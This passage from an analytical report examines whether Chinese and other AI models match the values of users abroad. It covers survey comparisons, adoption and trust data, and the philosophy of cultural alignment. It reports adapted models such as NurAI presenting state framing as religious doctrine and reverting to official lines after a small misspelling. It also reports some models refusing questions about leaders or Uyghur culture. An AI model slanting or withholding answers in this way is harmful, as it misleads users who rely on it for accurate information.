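The models differed in their overall scores but tended to fit the same people well or badly. Swedes were the best match on average and Bulgarians the worst, with a gap of 0.09, or nearly one point on a ten-point question. Muslims were the worst-matched social or religious group. Orthodox Christians also scored low, and Protestants were the best-matched denomination. The models were also a worse match for people who had less education or had difficulty living on their income. The researchers suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples explain part of the religious difference, because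 most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favour of equal rights.

The differences between countries, including the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people. Education and income therefore probably explain little of the gap. Nationality alone explained about as much of the variation in individual scores as all 15 personal characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. A devout Muslim in Sofia may therefore be poorly matched because of both nationality and religion, and the results give little reason to expect that switching from GPT to DeepSeek would remove either mismatch.

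A ranking by Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and other Christian organisations, appears to give a better result for religious users of Chinese models. It placed Qwen and DeepSeek high on Christian values. However, Gloo has a commercial interest in persuading its customers that models differ in this respect. A high place in its ranking also doesn't mean that a model's answers closely match the survey answers of Christians in, say, Nigeria or Brazil. Chinese public opinion is unlikely to explain the result, since people in China are much less religious than the world average.

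### Adding a country to the prompt

A model's default answers matter less if it adapts once it knows where the user lives. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this by putting 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic in Egypt, Hindi in India, Spanish in Colombia and English in Kenya. In one version, the prompt contained only the question in the local language. In another, the user also mentioned being from the country. In the others, the model had to answer as if it came from there or predict how someone from there would answer.

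The table shows the average gap between the models' answers and those of the local population, so lower numbers are better:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.341 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| User mentions the country | 0.336 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Persona from the country | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Prediction about a person there | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.283 |

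Qwen was neither the best nor the worst model overall. It came second to Claude when the models were given a persona and second to GPT-5.4 at prediction. It was weaker in the two situations most like ordinary use. Its answers were 0.034 further from local opinion in the local language than in English, the largest shift away of any model. When the user mentioned a country, Qwen was still slightly further from local opinion than in English, whereas the three American models moved closer. Gemini refused many questions, particularly in Arabic, so its averages cover fewer of them.

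All four models made their best predictions on religion. GPT-5.4, for example, put the countries in roughly the right order from most to least religious. The models were much worse at predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much people in India trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Models seem to reproduce a country's broad reputation more accurately than its people's opinions of their courts, police and government.

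The improvement was largest for countries whose values differ visibly from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, partly because the models' default answers started further from those countries' values. It was smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. A large improvement for Jordan does not mean the final answers fit Jordanians better than they fit Canadians.

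Liu and colleagues found that switching from English to the local language improved the match in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. Their eight languages included Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese, but no Arabic, Hindi or African language. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found the opposite in the Middle East and North Africa. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the match by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all of their 26 models did worse, including the ones built for Arabic. They note that the models may simply be less competent in these languages. Using the local language might therefore help a user in Lima but could give a user in Tehran answers further from Iranian opinion.

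### Models built for one country

A country can build its own models if neither American nor Chinese ones fit its population. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this works in India by comparing six models made for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral.

On the World Values Survey map, none of the 12 models was close to India on both axes. When the researchers asked the questions in English without a persona, the United States was closer to India than any of the models built for Indians. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the general models about 20 per cent closer to India, but the models built for Indians only 6 per cent closer.

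The researchers also used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were roughly neutral. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. More than half of Indian respondents called it very or somewhat good, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent.

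Sarvam-M, a retrained version of a Mistral model, leaned further towards American opinion than the original did. At least three of the other Indian models also began as Western ones. Retraining added little knowledge of Indian customs. On multiple-choice questions about these customs, Sarvam-M's accuracy was 79 per cent, against 81 per cent for the Mistral model. Gajendra scored 45 per cent, against 57 per cent for Llama 2, the model it is based on. Only Aryabhatta, based on Google's Gemma, improved on its original, by about three points.

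Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts, including essays about a favourite festival and a favourite food. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Both models' suggestions Westernised the writing or treated Indian culture as exotic. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of text by and about Indians, especially in pretraining. Retraining a finished model on Hindi can improve its Hindi without changing the cultural slant it acquired from its original training text.

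The same could happen to a local model based on a Chinese one, such as Malaysia's NurAI, which is built on DeepSeek. Malay text and religious rules may not be nearly enough to make NurAI reflect Malaysian opinion, though none of these studies tested it.

Wedgwood and colleagues obtained similar results for three small regional models. Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi all improved less at predicting local answers than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. Jais did slightly worse than its own English answers. These scores measure improvement from each model's starting point, so a regional model that began closer to its population would have had less room to improve. The regional models also had about eight billion parameters or fewer, which puts them at a disadvantage against the largest commercial systems.

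A little local data can make models' estimates of public opinion more accurate. Kambhatla and colleagues used real survey results to learn a simple formula for correcting the percentages that models gave. The correction improved the match in about 95 per cent of the combinations of survey, model and method they tried, and it often needed only one to ten examples. It also made the choice of model less important. The formula corrects only these estimates, so a chatbot would still give a user in Lagos the same advice.

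### What post-training hides

The fit may be poor partly because models withhold some answers. Zahraei and colleagues compared answers from 26 models, including Qwen, GPT and five Arabic models, with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They paid particular attention to 29 questions on subjects developers often treat as sensitive, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

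When a model refused one of these questions, the researchers examined its internal probabilities for the possible answers. These were slightly closer to local opinion (0.718) than the answers models gave when they did not refuse (0.690). In one version of OLMo, refusals on the sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 per cent over successive stages of post-training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. This suggests that post-training can stop a model from expressing what it has learned about a population without removing that knowledge.

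The effect is small and limited to a few subjects. When the researchers extended the test to 222 questions, the average difference disappeared. Even among the original 29 questions, they attributed the problem to withheld answers in only 11. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers were far from local opinion. Fewer refusals would not help with those nine, and the researchers expect that only training data from the region would.

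ALLaM, an Arabic model built for the Middle East, had a refusal rate 37.6 percentage points higher on sensitive questions than on harmless ones, the largest gap of any model tested. GPT-5, an American model, had almost no gap. It also gave the answers closest to local opinion on the sensitive questions, which cover the subjects where the Middle East differs most from the West.

### Chinese models and Asian languages

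Chinese developers might still understand their own region better than Western ones do. China has many minority languages, some also spoken across the border in Central Asia, and its companies have easy access to text in them. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) tests six Chinese and four Western open-weight models for such an advantage in 21 languages and variants, including Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and several European languages.

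The Chinese and Western models were good and bad at the same languages, with a correlation of 0.93. The Chinese models were clearly better only in Mandarin. They handled French and German well but sometimes could not even identify Kazakh or Uyghur. Wang and colleagues think that developers everywhere use similar training data and compete on the same, mostly English, tests. The developers of the Chinese model InternLM reported that English and Chinese web pages made up 86 per cent of its training data.

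The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. One of the six Chinese models was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained, which makes the Chinese and Western groups look more alike. A model can also be good at a language without giving answers that match its speakers' views, as the Indian models show. But the Chinese models were no better than the Western ones at Vietnamese, Thai or Indonesian, and they should have been if Chinese developers had used much more text from neighbouring countries than Western developers had.

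## Whether people in other regions trust, choose or are persuaded by Chinese models

The claim's last premise is that people choose, trust or are persuaded by a model because it shares their values. Chinese models match the values of most populations outside China no better than Western models do, yet developers and chatbot users in many developing countries have adopted them. There is much more evidence about choice than about trust or persuasion, and most of it suggests that people choose models for other reasons.

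### Visits to chatbot websites

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, compared the use of Chinese and American chatbots country by country. They used estimates of web traffic from 135 countries to 7 American and 13 Chinese services between April 2024 and August 2025.

In 2024 Chinese chatbots had few users outside mainland China and Hong Kong. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models and was free to use. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, and their share of all visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent. By August the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, as visits to Chinese services declined and visits to American ones kept growing.

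The Chinese share rose from 2024 to 2025 in every country. It exceeded 20 per cent in 11 countries and 10 per cent in 30. It went from 5.1 to 35.3 per cent in Yemen and from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent in the United States. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were mainly in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia.

After R1's release, Chinese models tended to have higher shares in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.25 with income per person). The relationship remained when Wang and Siler-Evans controlled for each country's earlier share and political freedom. But a correlation of that size means income accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries.

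Shared values do not easily explain this pattern. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that South America and most of Africa are closer in values to the United States than to China, yet Chinese chatbots gained more there than in East Asia. Wang and Siler-Evans did not include values in their analysis. A proper test would compare Chinese chatbots' share in each country with how far that country's values are from China's, after controlling for income and access to American services.

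Web traffic figures also leave out phone apps, models that people run on their own computers, and companies that connect their software directly to a model. They probably understate the use of Chinese models, because people can download more of the leading Chinese models than of the leading Western ones.

### Developers and downloads

Chinese models are much more popular among developers. They account for about half of the use on OpenRouter, which resells access to some 400 models, up from less than a quarter a year earlier, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). Wang and Siler-Evans put the Chinese share of OpenRouter use at roughly 16 per cent in August 2025, when Chinese services received only about 6 per cent of chatbot visits. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking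 for the best model at a given price, so its figures are weak evidence about the general public in any country.

Downloads show a similar shift. By late 2025 Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the largest library of open models, and Chinese models made up more than 45 per cent of downloads among leading open models, according to the Atlantic Council. These figures exclude closed models such as Claude and most versions of GPT. They also don't measure how many people use each model, since a downloaded model may serve many customers or none.

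Many of those customers would not know which model they were using, so they could not have chosen it for its values. Colville and colleagues report that developers had built more than 2,800 models on one small version of Qwen2.5, and that Chinese licences often let developers leave out the name of the model they built on.

Developers in Indonesia generally pick the cheapest model, which is often Chinese. But Damar Juniarto, who has worked with students at ten Indonesian universities, told The Wire China that none of the students used Qwen or DeepSeek daily and that they relied mainly on ChatGPT. A representative of a large Chinese technology company said its efforts to sell AI in Indonesia were about as useful as "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot".

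### Price, open weights, access and language

Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price explains the website visits. Chinese companies charged between a sixth and a quarter of American prices in mid-2025, but about 98 per cent of ChatGPT users paid nothing, so the difference did not affect most people.

Developers see what a model costs, because they pay for each piece of text it processes or for the computers that run it. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026) reports that Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used an open Chinese model to build a search system for about a million legal documents. It cost about $25,000, and he estimates that a commercial American model such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI start-up, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models. He said that Kenya has few AI chips and that these models need less computing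 power.

Xinhua and 张's newspaper both belong to the Chinese state and have an interest in success stories. But Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes a New York Times passage that gives the same explanation, that people want the best system at the lowest cost.

Open weights are attractive for reasons besides price. Some African developers told Zhang that using an American model was like renting a house and using a Chinese one was more like owning it. Developers can retrain a downloaded model on their own data and keep using it if the supplier changes its terms. Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist in Malaysia, told The Wire China that his firm wants the biggest model and that no Western open model of that size is available. If an American company released one, developers like Shee would have a reason to switch even if the model's values were the same as before.

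Some people use Chinese models because they have little access to American ones. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the market in each country from data that its own products collect. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives the highest figures:

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
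| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |

Belarus, Cuba and Syria have very different cultures, but in each of them American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. AI use is also low in Belarus and Cuba, so a large share for DeepSeek there may represent few people. DeepSeek was popular in many places where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

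Microsoft's share estimates for Africa are lower. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* gives 18 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 per cent for Zimbabwe, though other press accounts give lower figures. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's growth in Africa to its free chatbot, its permissive licence, and promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and Microsoft's president has cited these figures when calling for development banks to invest in Western AI abroad.

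Government restrictions can also keep DeepSeek's share low. ChinaFile reports that Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have restricted it on official devices, mainly because of worries about data and security. A low share in Canada or a high share in Cuba is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's values match those of people there. Colville and colleagues cite a survey from early 2025 in which 87 per cent of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models.

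The number of languages supported varies among both Chinese and American companies. In mid-2025 Alibaba listed 119 languages for Qwen3, Google 111 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 102 for R1, while Anthropic listed 15 for Claude Opus 4 and ByteDance three for a version of Doubao. Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that language does not explain the overall pattern, but they warn that these lists don't measure how well a model handles each language.

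How well a model handles local languages can decide whether a developer chooses it. Ernest Mwebaze, a Ugandan developer, compared American and Chinese models on his country's dozens of languages. He was surprised to find that Alibaba's model did better than Meta's and Google's, and it also cost less. His system, Sunflower, now gives farmers weather information and advice in their own languages. Farmers may value this service highly without sharing any of the model's views.

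The Singaporean start-up Alteredverse comes closer to choosing a model for its character. It uses Qwen for the people users meet in its virtual worlds because it thinks Qwen gives them more personality than Meta's open models do. Its engineers prefer Claude for writing software. But a lively style can appeal to people regardless of the values a model expresses, and the company also saves money by using Alibaba's servers.

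Wang and Siler-Evans think people began to use Chinese chatbots once DeepSeek was good enough, because switching takes almost no effort. They treat a country's political ties with China as a secondary influence and leave open what else determines people's choices. Political ties would not be evidence of shared values, since a government can be friendly with Beijing while its citizens disagree with the Chinese public about religion or family life.

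### Trust in models and in countries

In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Most respondents who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

Respondents trusted models from their own country most. Japanese models came next, with American ones just behind, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Few people outside Japan have used a Japanese chatbot, so many respondents were probably judging the country rather than its models. The overall ranking combines rich and developing countries, so it may not hold in Nigeria or Indonesia.

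Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The median share across these countries who said they did was 27 per cent for China, 37 per cent for the United States and 53 per cent for the European Union (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

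Many people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia seem willing to trust both China and the United States. In all four countries, more people trusted China than distrusted it. At least six in ten people in Kenya and Nigeria, and at least half in Indonesia and South Africa, also trusted the United States.

The answers depended heavily on people's opinion of the country. In Turkey, 55 per cent of those with a favourable opinion of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with an unfavourable one. The gap for the United States was wider, at 57 to 12 per cent. These opinions can change faster than basic values. According to Pew Research Center (2026), most people in its surveys viewed the United States more positively than China in 2025, but most no longer did in the spring of 2026. Trust in Chinese AI could therefore have risen since the earlier survey without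 any change in the models or in people's values.

The polling company Morning Consult asks about a particular product. In 28 countries it measured net trust in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust it to do the right thing minus the share who don't. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives these results, among others:

| Region | Country | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria | 80.4 |
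| Africa | Egypt | 54.7 |
| Middle East | Saudi Arabia | 55.2 |
| Asia | India | 72.5 |
| Asia | Vietnam | 59.6 |
| Asia | Indonesia | 54.8 |
| South America | Brazil | 55.5 |
| North America | United States | 18.0 |
| North America | Canada | 3.0 |

Net trust in ChatGPT was about three times as high in Egypt as in the United States, although Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4, like DeepSeek, matched American opinion well and Egyptian opinion poorly. Part of the difference in trust may come from greater optimism about technology in Egypt or from how people in each country answer surveys. Even so, ChatGPT has earned wide trust in Egypt despite the poor match, which suggests that people don't need to share a model's values to trust it.

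Laughlin reports results for DeepSeek only in the United States, so we cannot tell whether Nigerians trust it more or less than ChatGPT. Polls like this also measure reputation. Researchers could test whether people trust the answers themselves by showing participants replies from several models without naming the makers, then asking which they believe. Naming the makers for half of the participants would show how much a Chinese or American label changes the result.

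### Trust among Chinese users

People in China trust AI far more than people in most Western countries do. In an Edelman poll of November 2025, 87 per cent of respondents in China trusted it, compared with 67 per cent in Brazil and 32 per cent in the United States, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). The poll asked about AI in general, not Chinese models.

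Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?* in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen preferred Chinese tools. One respondent said a local model "feels more aligned with our values" and added, "it's 'ours'". Others wanted their data to stay in China, and a teacher compared using Doubao to supporting her own team.

These users seem to connect trust with shared values, but they may be wrong to think the models share theirs. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models' moral ratings were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. The users' trust seems to come mainly from national identity, so it would not extend to users in other countries. A Kenyan who reasoned the same way would prefer a Kenyan model, just as respondents in the Public First poll preferred models from their own countries.

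Several interviewees also trusted different models for different purposes. A student used DeepSeek so that her information would stay in China, but she complained about her university to ChatGPT because she thought the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer considered ChatGPT more trustworthy about the government's shortcomings because Chinese models gave him only ready-made answers. Twenty people from one city can't represent all Chinese users, but their accounts show that even people who feel a model is theirs can notice official framing and discount it.

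### Persuasion

People outside China might also discount official framing or not notice it. Colville and colleagues say it is hard to predict how users will react when a chatbot mixes facts with propaganda. Some may accept both, and others may reject both as lies.

The closest earlier evidence is about state media. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, Mattingly and colleagues report a randomised experiment in 19 countries that used real messages from the Chinese and American governments. The Chinese messages moved the average respondent from slightly preferring the American political and economic model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. When people saw messages from both governments, the American ones were less persuasive.

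The Chinese messages strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. People can find that argument convincing without sharing Chinese views on religion, family or authority, because almost everyone wants a competent government. The experiment therefore suggests that Chinese official messages can persuade foreign audiences, but it isn't evidence that shared values make them persuasive.

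With a chatbot, unlike a broadcaster, the user chooses the subject, so someone who asks only about homework or recipes may never read anything about the Party. But a chatbot can also answer a user's objections, and its replies do not look like government messages.

Researchers could test persuasion directly by recording the opinions of people in, for example, Kenya, Indonesia, Egypt and Brazil, then randomly assigning them to discuss a topic with a Chinese model, a Western model or neither. The topics should include China's political system and a question of private morality, such as arranged marriage. The researchers would measure opinions again immediately afterwards and a month later, and would hide the models' names from half of the participants.

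Before the conversation, the researchers could measure how closely each participant's values match the model's, because premise 4 predicts that people whose values are closer to the model's will change their opinions more. They could also add a group that talks with the Western model when it is instructed to use official Chinese framing. This would separate the effect of the framing from differences in how well the two models write.

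To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, a tenth of a standard deviation, such an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. Researchers who want a separate answer for each country would need that many people per group in every country.

### NurAI

Developers can add local values to a Chinese model. Malaysia's NurAI, the DeepSeek-based chatbot for Muslims, is the best-documented case. Zetrix AI, which runs online government services in Malaysia, built it for users there and in Indonesia, with technical help from DeepSeek's team. Zetrix also has a joint AI centre with an enterprise of the provincial government of Guangxi, in southern China. The province put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into the centre.

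NurAI draws on material from Islamic scholars in Southeast Asia and answers in Malay, Indonesian, Arabic and English. A location setting adjusts its answers for Malaysian, Indonesian or international users. When Colville and colleagues asked about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, its English answers emphasised the suffering of LGBT people, while its Malay and Indonesian answers urged them to "turn towards Allah" and reform themselves. But when the user claimed to be LGBT and wanted to protect their rights, its answers in both English and Malay described such actions as forbidden.

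NurAI repeated official Chinese positions on human rights in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs are Muslims, but not on Tibet or Taiwan. In Malay and Indonesian, it said only good things about China's international reputation. On some other sensitive subjects, its answers in those languages were more balanced than in English and cited Western news.

At times it presented Beijing's positions in religious terms. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it answered that this would violate an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. When asked whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it replied that people should not judge others hastily without knowing the real situation. It also refused to recommend any programme for preserving Uyghur culture, citing possible security implications.

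Small changes to a question could bring back the Chinese model's original behaviour. NurAI gave a balanced answer to an English question about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the researchers misspelt "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

NurAI's religious answers probably come from the material and training that Zetrix added, while its framing of Xinjiang most likely comes from DeepSeek. That framing may be a poor fit for NurAI's intended users, since Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. NurAI could therefore match many of its users' views on family and religion while giving them an account of Muslims in China that they would reject if they recognised its source.

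The China Media Project's evidence is qualitative. Colville and colleagues usually asked each question three times and described notable answers, so they can't say how often NurAI gives official framing. They studied NurAI's answers, not the people who read them. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the work. The Wire China later reported similar answers about Uyghurs and LGBTQ people, but Colville also wrote that article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

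### Adapted models in Japan, the Emirates and India

The Japanese company Abeja used government grants to build a model based on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answers included the allegations but added Beijing's denials, and one explicitly leaned toward supporting the Chinese government's position. The researchers also asked about islands that Japan administers and China claims. The model acknowledged Japanese control when the question used only the Japanese name, Senkaku, but called the islands Chinese territory since ancient times when the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

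Few Japanese users would share that position, and Abeja has no obvious reason to want it. The slant most likely survived because the company did not find it or did not spend enough on retraining to remove it. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models, and found some official framing in all of them.

In other cases, an adapted model favoured the government of the country where it was built. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked it in English about abuses in prisons that the Emirates ran in Yemen, it gave the facts. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and pointed out that the government denied any wrongdoing. In early 2025, Indian companies' models based on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

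The models may have inherited a general caution about political leaders from DeepSeek, or the Indian companies may have added the restriction themselves. Either way, the Indian refusals protect Modi from criticism, but they do not show that the models share Indian users' values.

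## Whether a model ought to match the values of its users

The makers of NurAI assumed that a good chatbot shares its users' values, and much of the criticism of Western models rests on the same assumption. Surveys can show how closely a model matches a population, but not whether a close match is desirable. The argument that it is might run as follows:

1. A people has a claim to AI services that work on its own terms.
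2. People's answers to surveys express those terms.
3. A model's defaults, the answers it gives when nobody asks for a particular viewpoint, should therefore follow the survey answers of its users' society.

### The case for matching

The case for matching users' values rests mainly on the fact that every model has some default values, so one that does not follow local values follows somebody else's. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a test of 19 models in 107 languages, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Most of the models agreed only weakly with the preferences that researchers had measured in each country. The paper argues that a model used in a hundred countries "carries the moral defaults of one population into all of ...".

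Critics argue that a model whose values differ from its users' imposes those values on them. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that building AI on a single moral doctrine would force that doctrine on people who reject it. *Culture in the Code* (2026) adds that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as cultural hegemony. For example, a model with American defaults will probably advise a parent in Lagos against smacking a disobedient child, even if the parent considers it a duty.

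The complaint is stronger because a handful of models give similar moral advice in nearly every country, usually in private, whereas a foreign film or schoolteacher competes with local ones. People in Nairobi or Dhaka did not choose the values behind that advice and have no vote on them. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) therefore proposes that an AI system should learn the norms of the culture around it by observing how people there behave, instead of following a universal code that its designers wrote.

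Many users seem to want some form of cultural alignment. Yao, Hwang and colleagues surveyed people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026). More than 80 per cent considered cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and some said they did not ask models about personal matters partly because the models' values differed from their own. But people who want cultural alignment may want a model that understands local customs rather than one that agrees with the majority.

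These are good reasons not to give everyone American defaults. Whether survey answers should replace those defaults depends on whose views the surveys record and how people came to hold those views.

### States, majorities and individuals

A government's values can differ from its people's. For example, a ruling party might teach that citizens should report neighbours who criticise the leader, while seventy per cent of the population privately reject this. A model trained on the country's newspapers would repeat the party's teaching and appear to share local values, but most of its users would disagree with what it said.

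A survey might not reveal the problem. If 30 per cent of the population accept the doctrine, and half of the rest tell the interviewer that they do, the survey will show 65 per cent acceptance. A developer who matched the model to the survey would build in the party's doctrine even though most people reject it. The same objection applies to models that follow Chinese rules on political content, and it is stronger abroad, where the users' own government did not write the rules.

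A model matched to the majority view in an honest survey still leaves out the minority. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in their four countries and compared them on Schwartz's ten basic values. The average difference between groups within a country, such as age groups, regions and ethnic groups, was 0.306, only slightly less than the 0.354 between countries. Wightman and colleagues also found that both nationality and personal characteristics mattered in their European comparison. Matching a country's average could therefore serve many of its citizens almost as badly as a foreign default would.

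People also belong to several groups at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of someone whose religion and nation take opposite positions on abortion. A developer who promises to match this person's culture has to choose between the religion's position and the nation's, and the survey doesn't settle which to choose.

Yao and colleagues asked participants to describe both their own values and those their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When models imitated members of a community, they usually came closer to the expected values than to the ones people held themselves. A model that answers "as a Korean would" may therefore give the values Koreans think their community expects instead of their own. The models also tended to match adults under 45 better than older people.

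Even a person's own questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what that person would want in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues asked participants to choose a realistic question, write an answer to it and rank the values behind the answer. Participants' questionnaire answers correctly predicted the order of pairs of these values about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices. A language model sorted the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's categories, so sorting errors may partly explain the weak relationship.

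Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, object to taking values from standard surveys and embedding them in a model. They propose asking users which values matter for the system they are using, and letting them shape how they interact with it. For example, people may want a homework tutor to respect a teacher's authority, but not want a program that helps them complain about a landlord to defer to the landlord.

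### Adaptive preferences and censorship

The opinions people give in a survey can be sincere even if a censor has spent decades deciding what they may read. Philosophers have discussed a related problem called adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines these as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can get less. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

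The social theorist Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous, or not fully the person's own. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned about deprivation. A woman who never had a chance to go to school may say that girls don't need an education. If most women in her district agree, a model that matches local opinion would give her daughter the same advice.

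Other philosophers think this criticism goes too far. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and that the test should be how the person judges the preference. A man who cannot afford to travel and comes to love gardening has made no mistake. Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if such a preference is bad, it is not bad because it is adaptive. On that view, critics of the woman's opinion about schooling should explain what is wrong with missing school, not how she came to accept it.

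Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences* that outsiders who define adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy will tend to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining them by their effect on well-being, using a concept of well-being that allows for cultural differences. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains her further criticism that defining them as a lack of autonomy treats deprived people's attitudes as the problem, when their deprivation is what needs to change.

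Defenders of matching can make a similar reply about censorship, since everyone's surroundings shape their opinions. Americans learn theirs from schools, churches, advertising and partisan television, yet few people would ignore a survey of Americans for that reason. If outsiders could dismiss any opinion that has a social cause, they could dismiss every opinion, and they would probably start with those of people in poor or unfree countries.

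This reply is right that a social cause does not discredit an opinion, but censorship also removes information, whereas the fox in the fable knows that the grapes exist. People who approve of their country's courts may never have had a chance to read about a wrongful conviction. One way to tell the cases apart, suggested by Bruckner's test, is to ask whether people would keep an opinion after learning what the censor had withheld. They would probably keep their views on caring for elderly parents, since most have seen for themselves what it involves, but they might change their opinion of a minister if they learned about corruption that the newspapers never mentioned.

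A model can respect people whose opinions rest on incomplete information without agreeing with them. It can supply the missing information and let them judge it, which would treat their opinions as their own and give them the chance to change their minds.

### Questions of fact

If 90 per cent of a population believed that nobody had died around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a model that agreed would match their beliefs well but still be wrong, because what happened does not depend on anyone's culture. The argument that people should be served on their own terms cannot justify giving them false answers, since people who ask what happened normally want to know.

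Many moral questions have a factual part. Evidence can help establish whether smacking harms children, but not how much authority parents should have over them. A model can give users in Lagos and Stockholm the same evidence and let them reach different conclusions. A developer who matched a model only to users' conclusions would risk building in any factual mistakes behind them.

### Relativism and universalism

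Some defenders of matching would say that once the facts are settled, the remaining disagreement over values has no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive relativism, the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, from metaethical relativism, the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On the second view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another.

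The World Values Survey can provide evidence only for the first claim. To infer the second from the first, a relativist has to show that people could not settle their disagreements by reasoning, even with all the facts. The relativist also has to rule out other explanations, such as that moral truths exist but nobody can know them, or that there are no moral truths of any kind.

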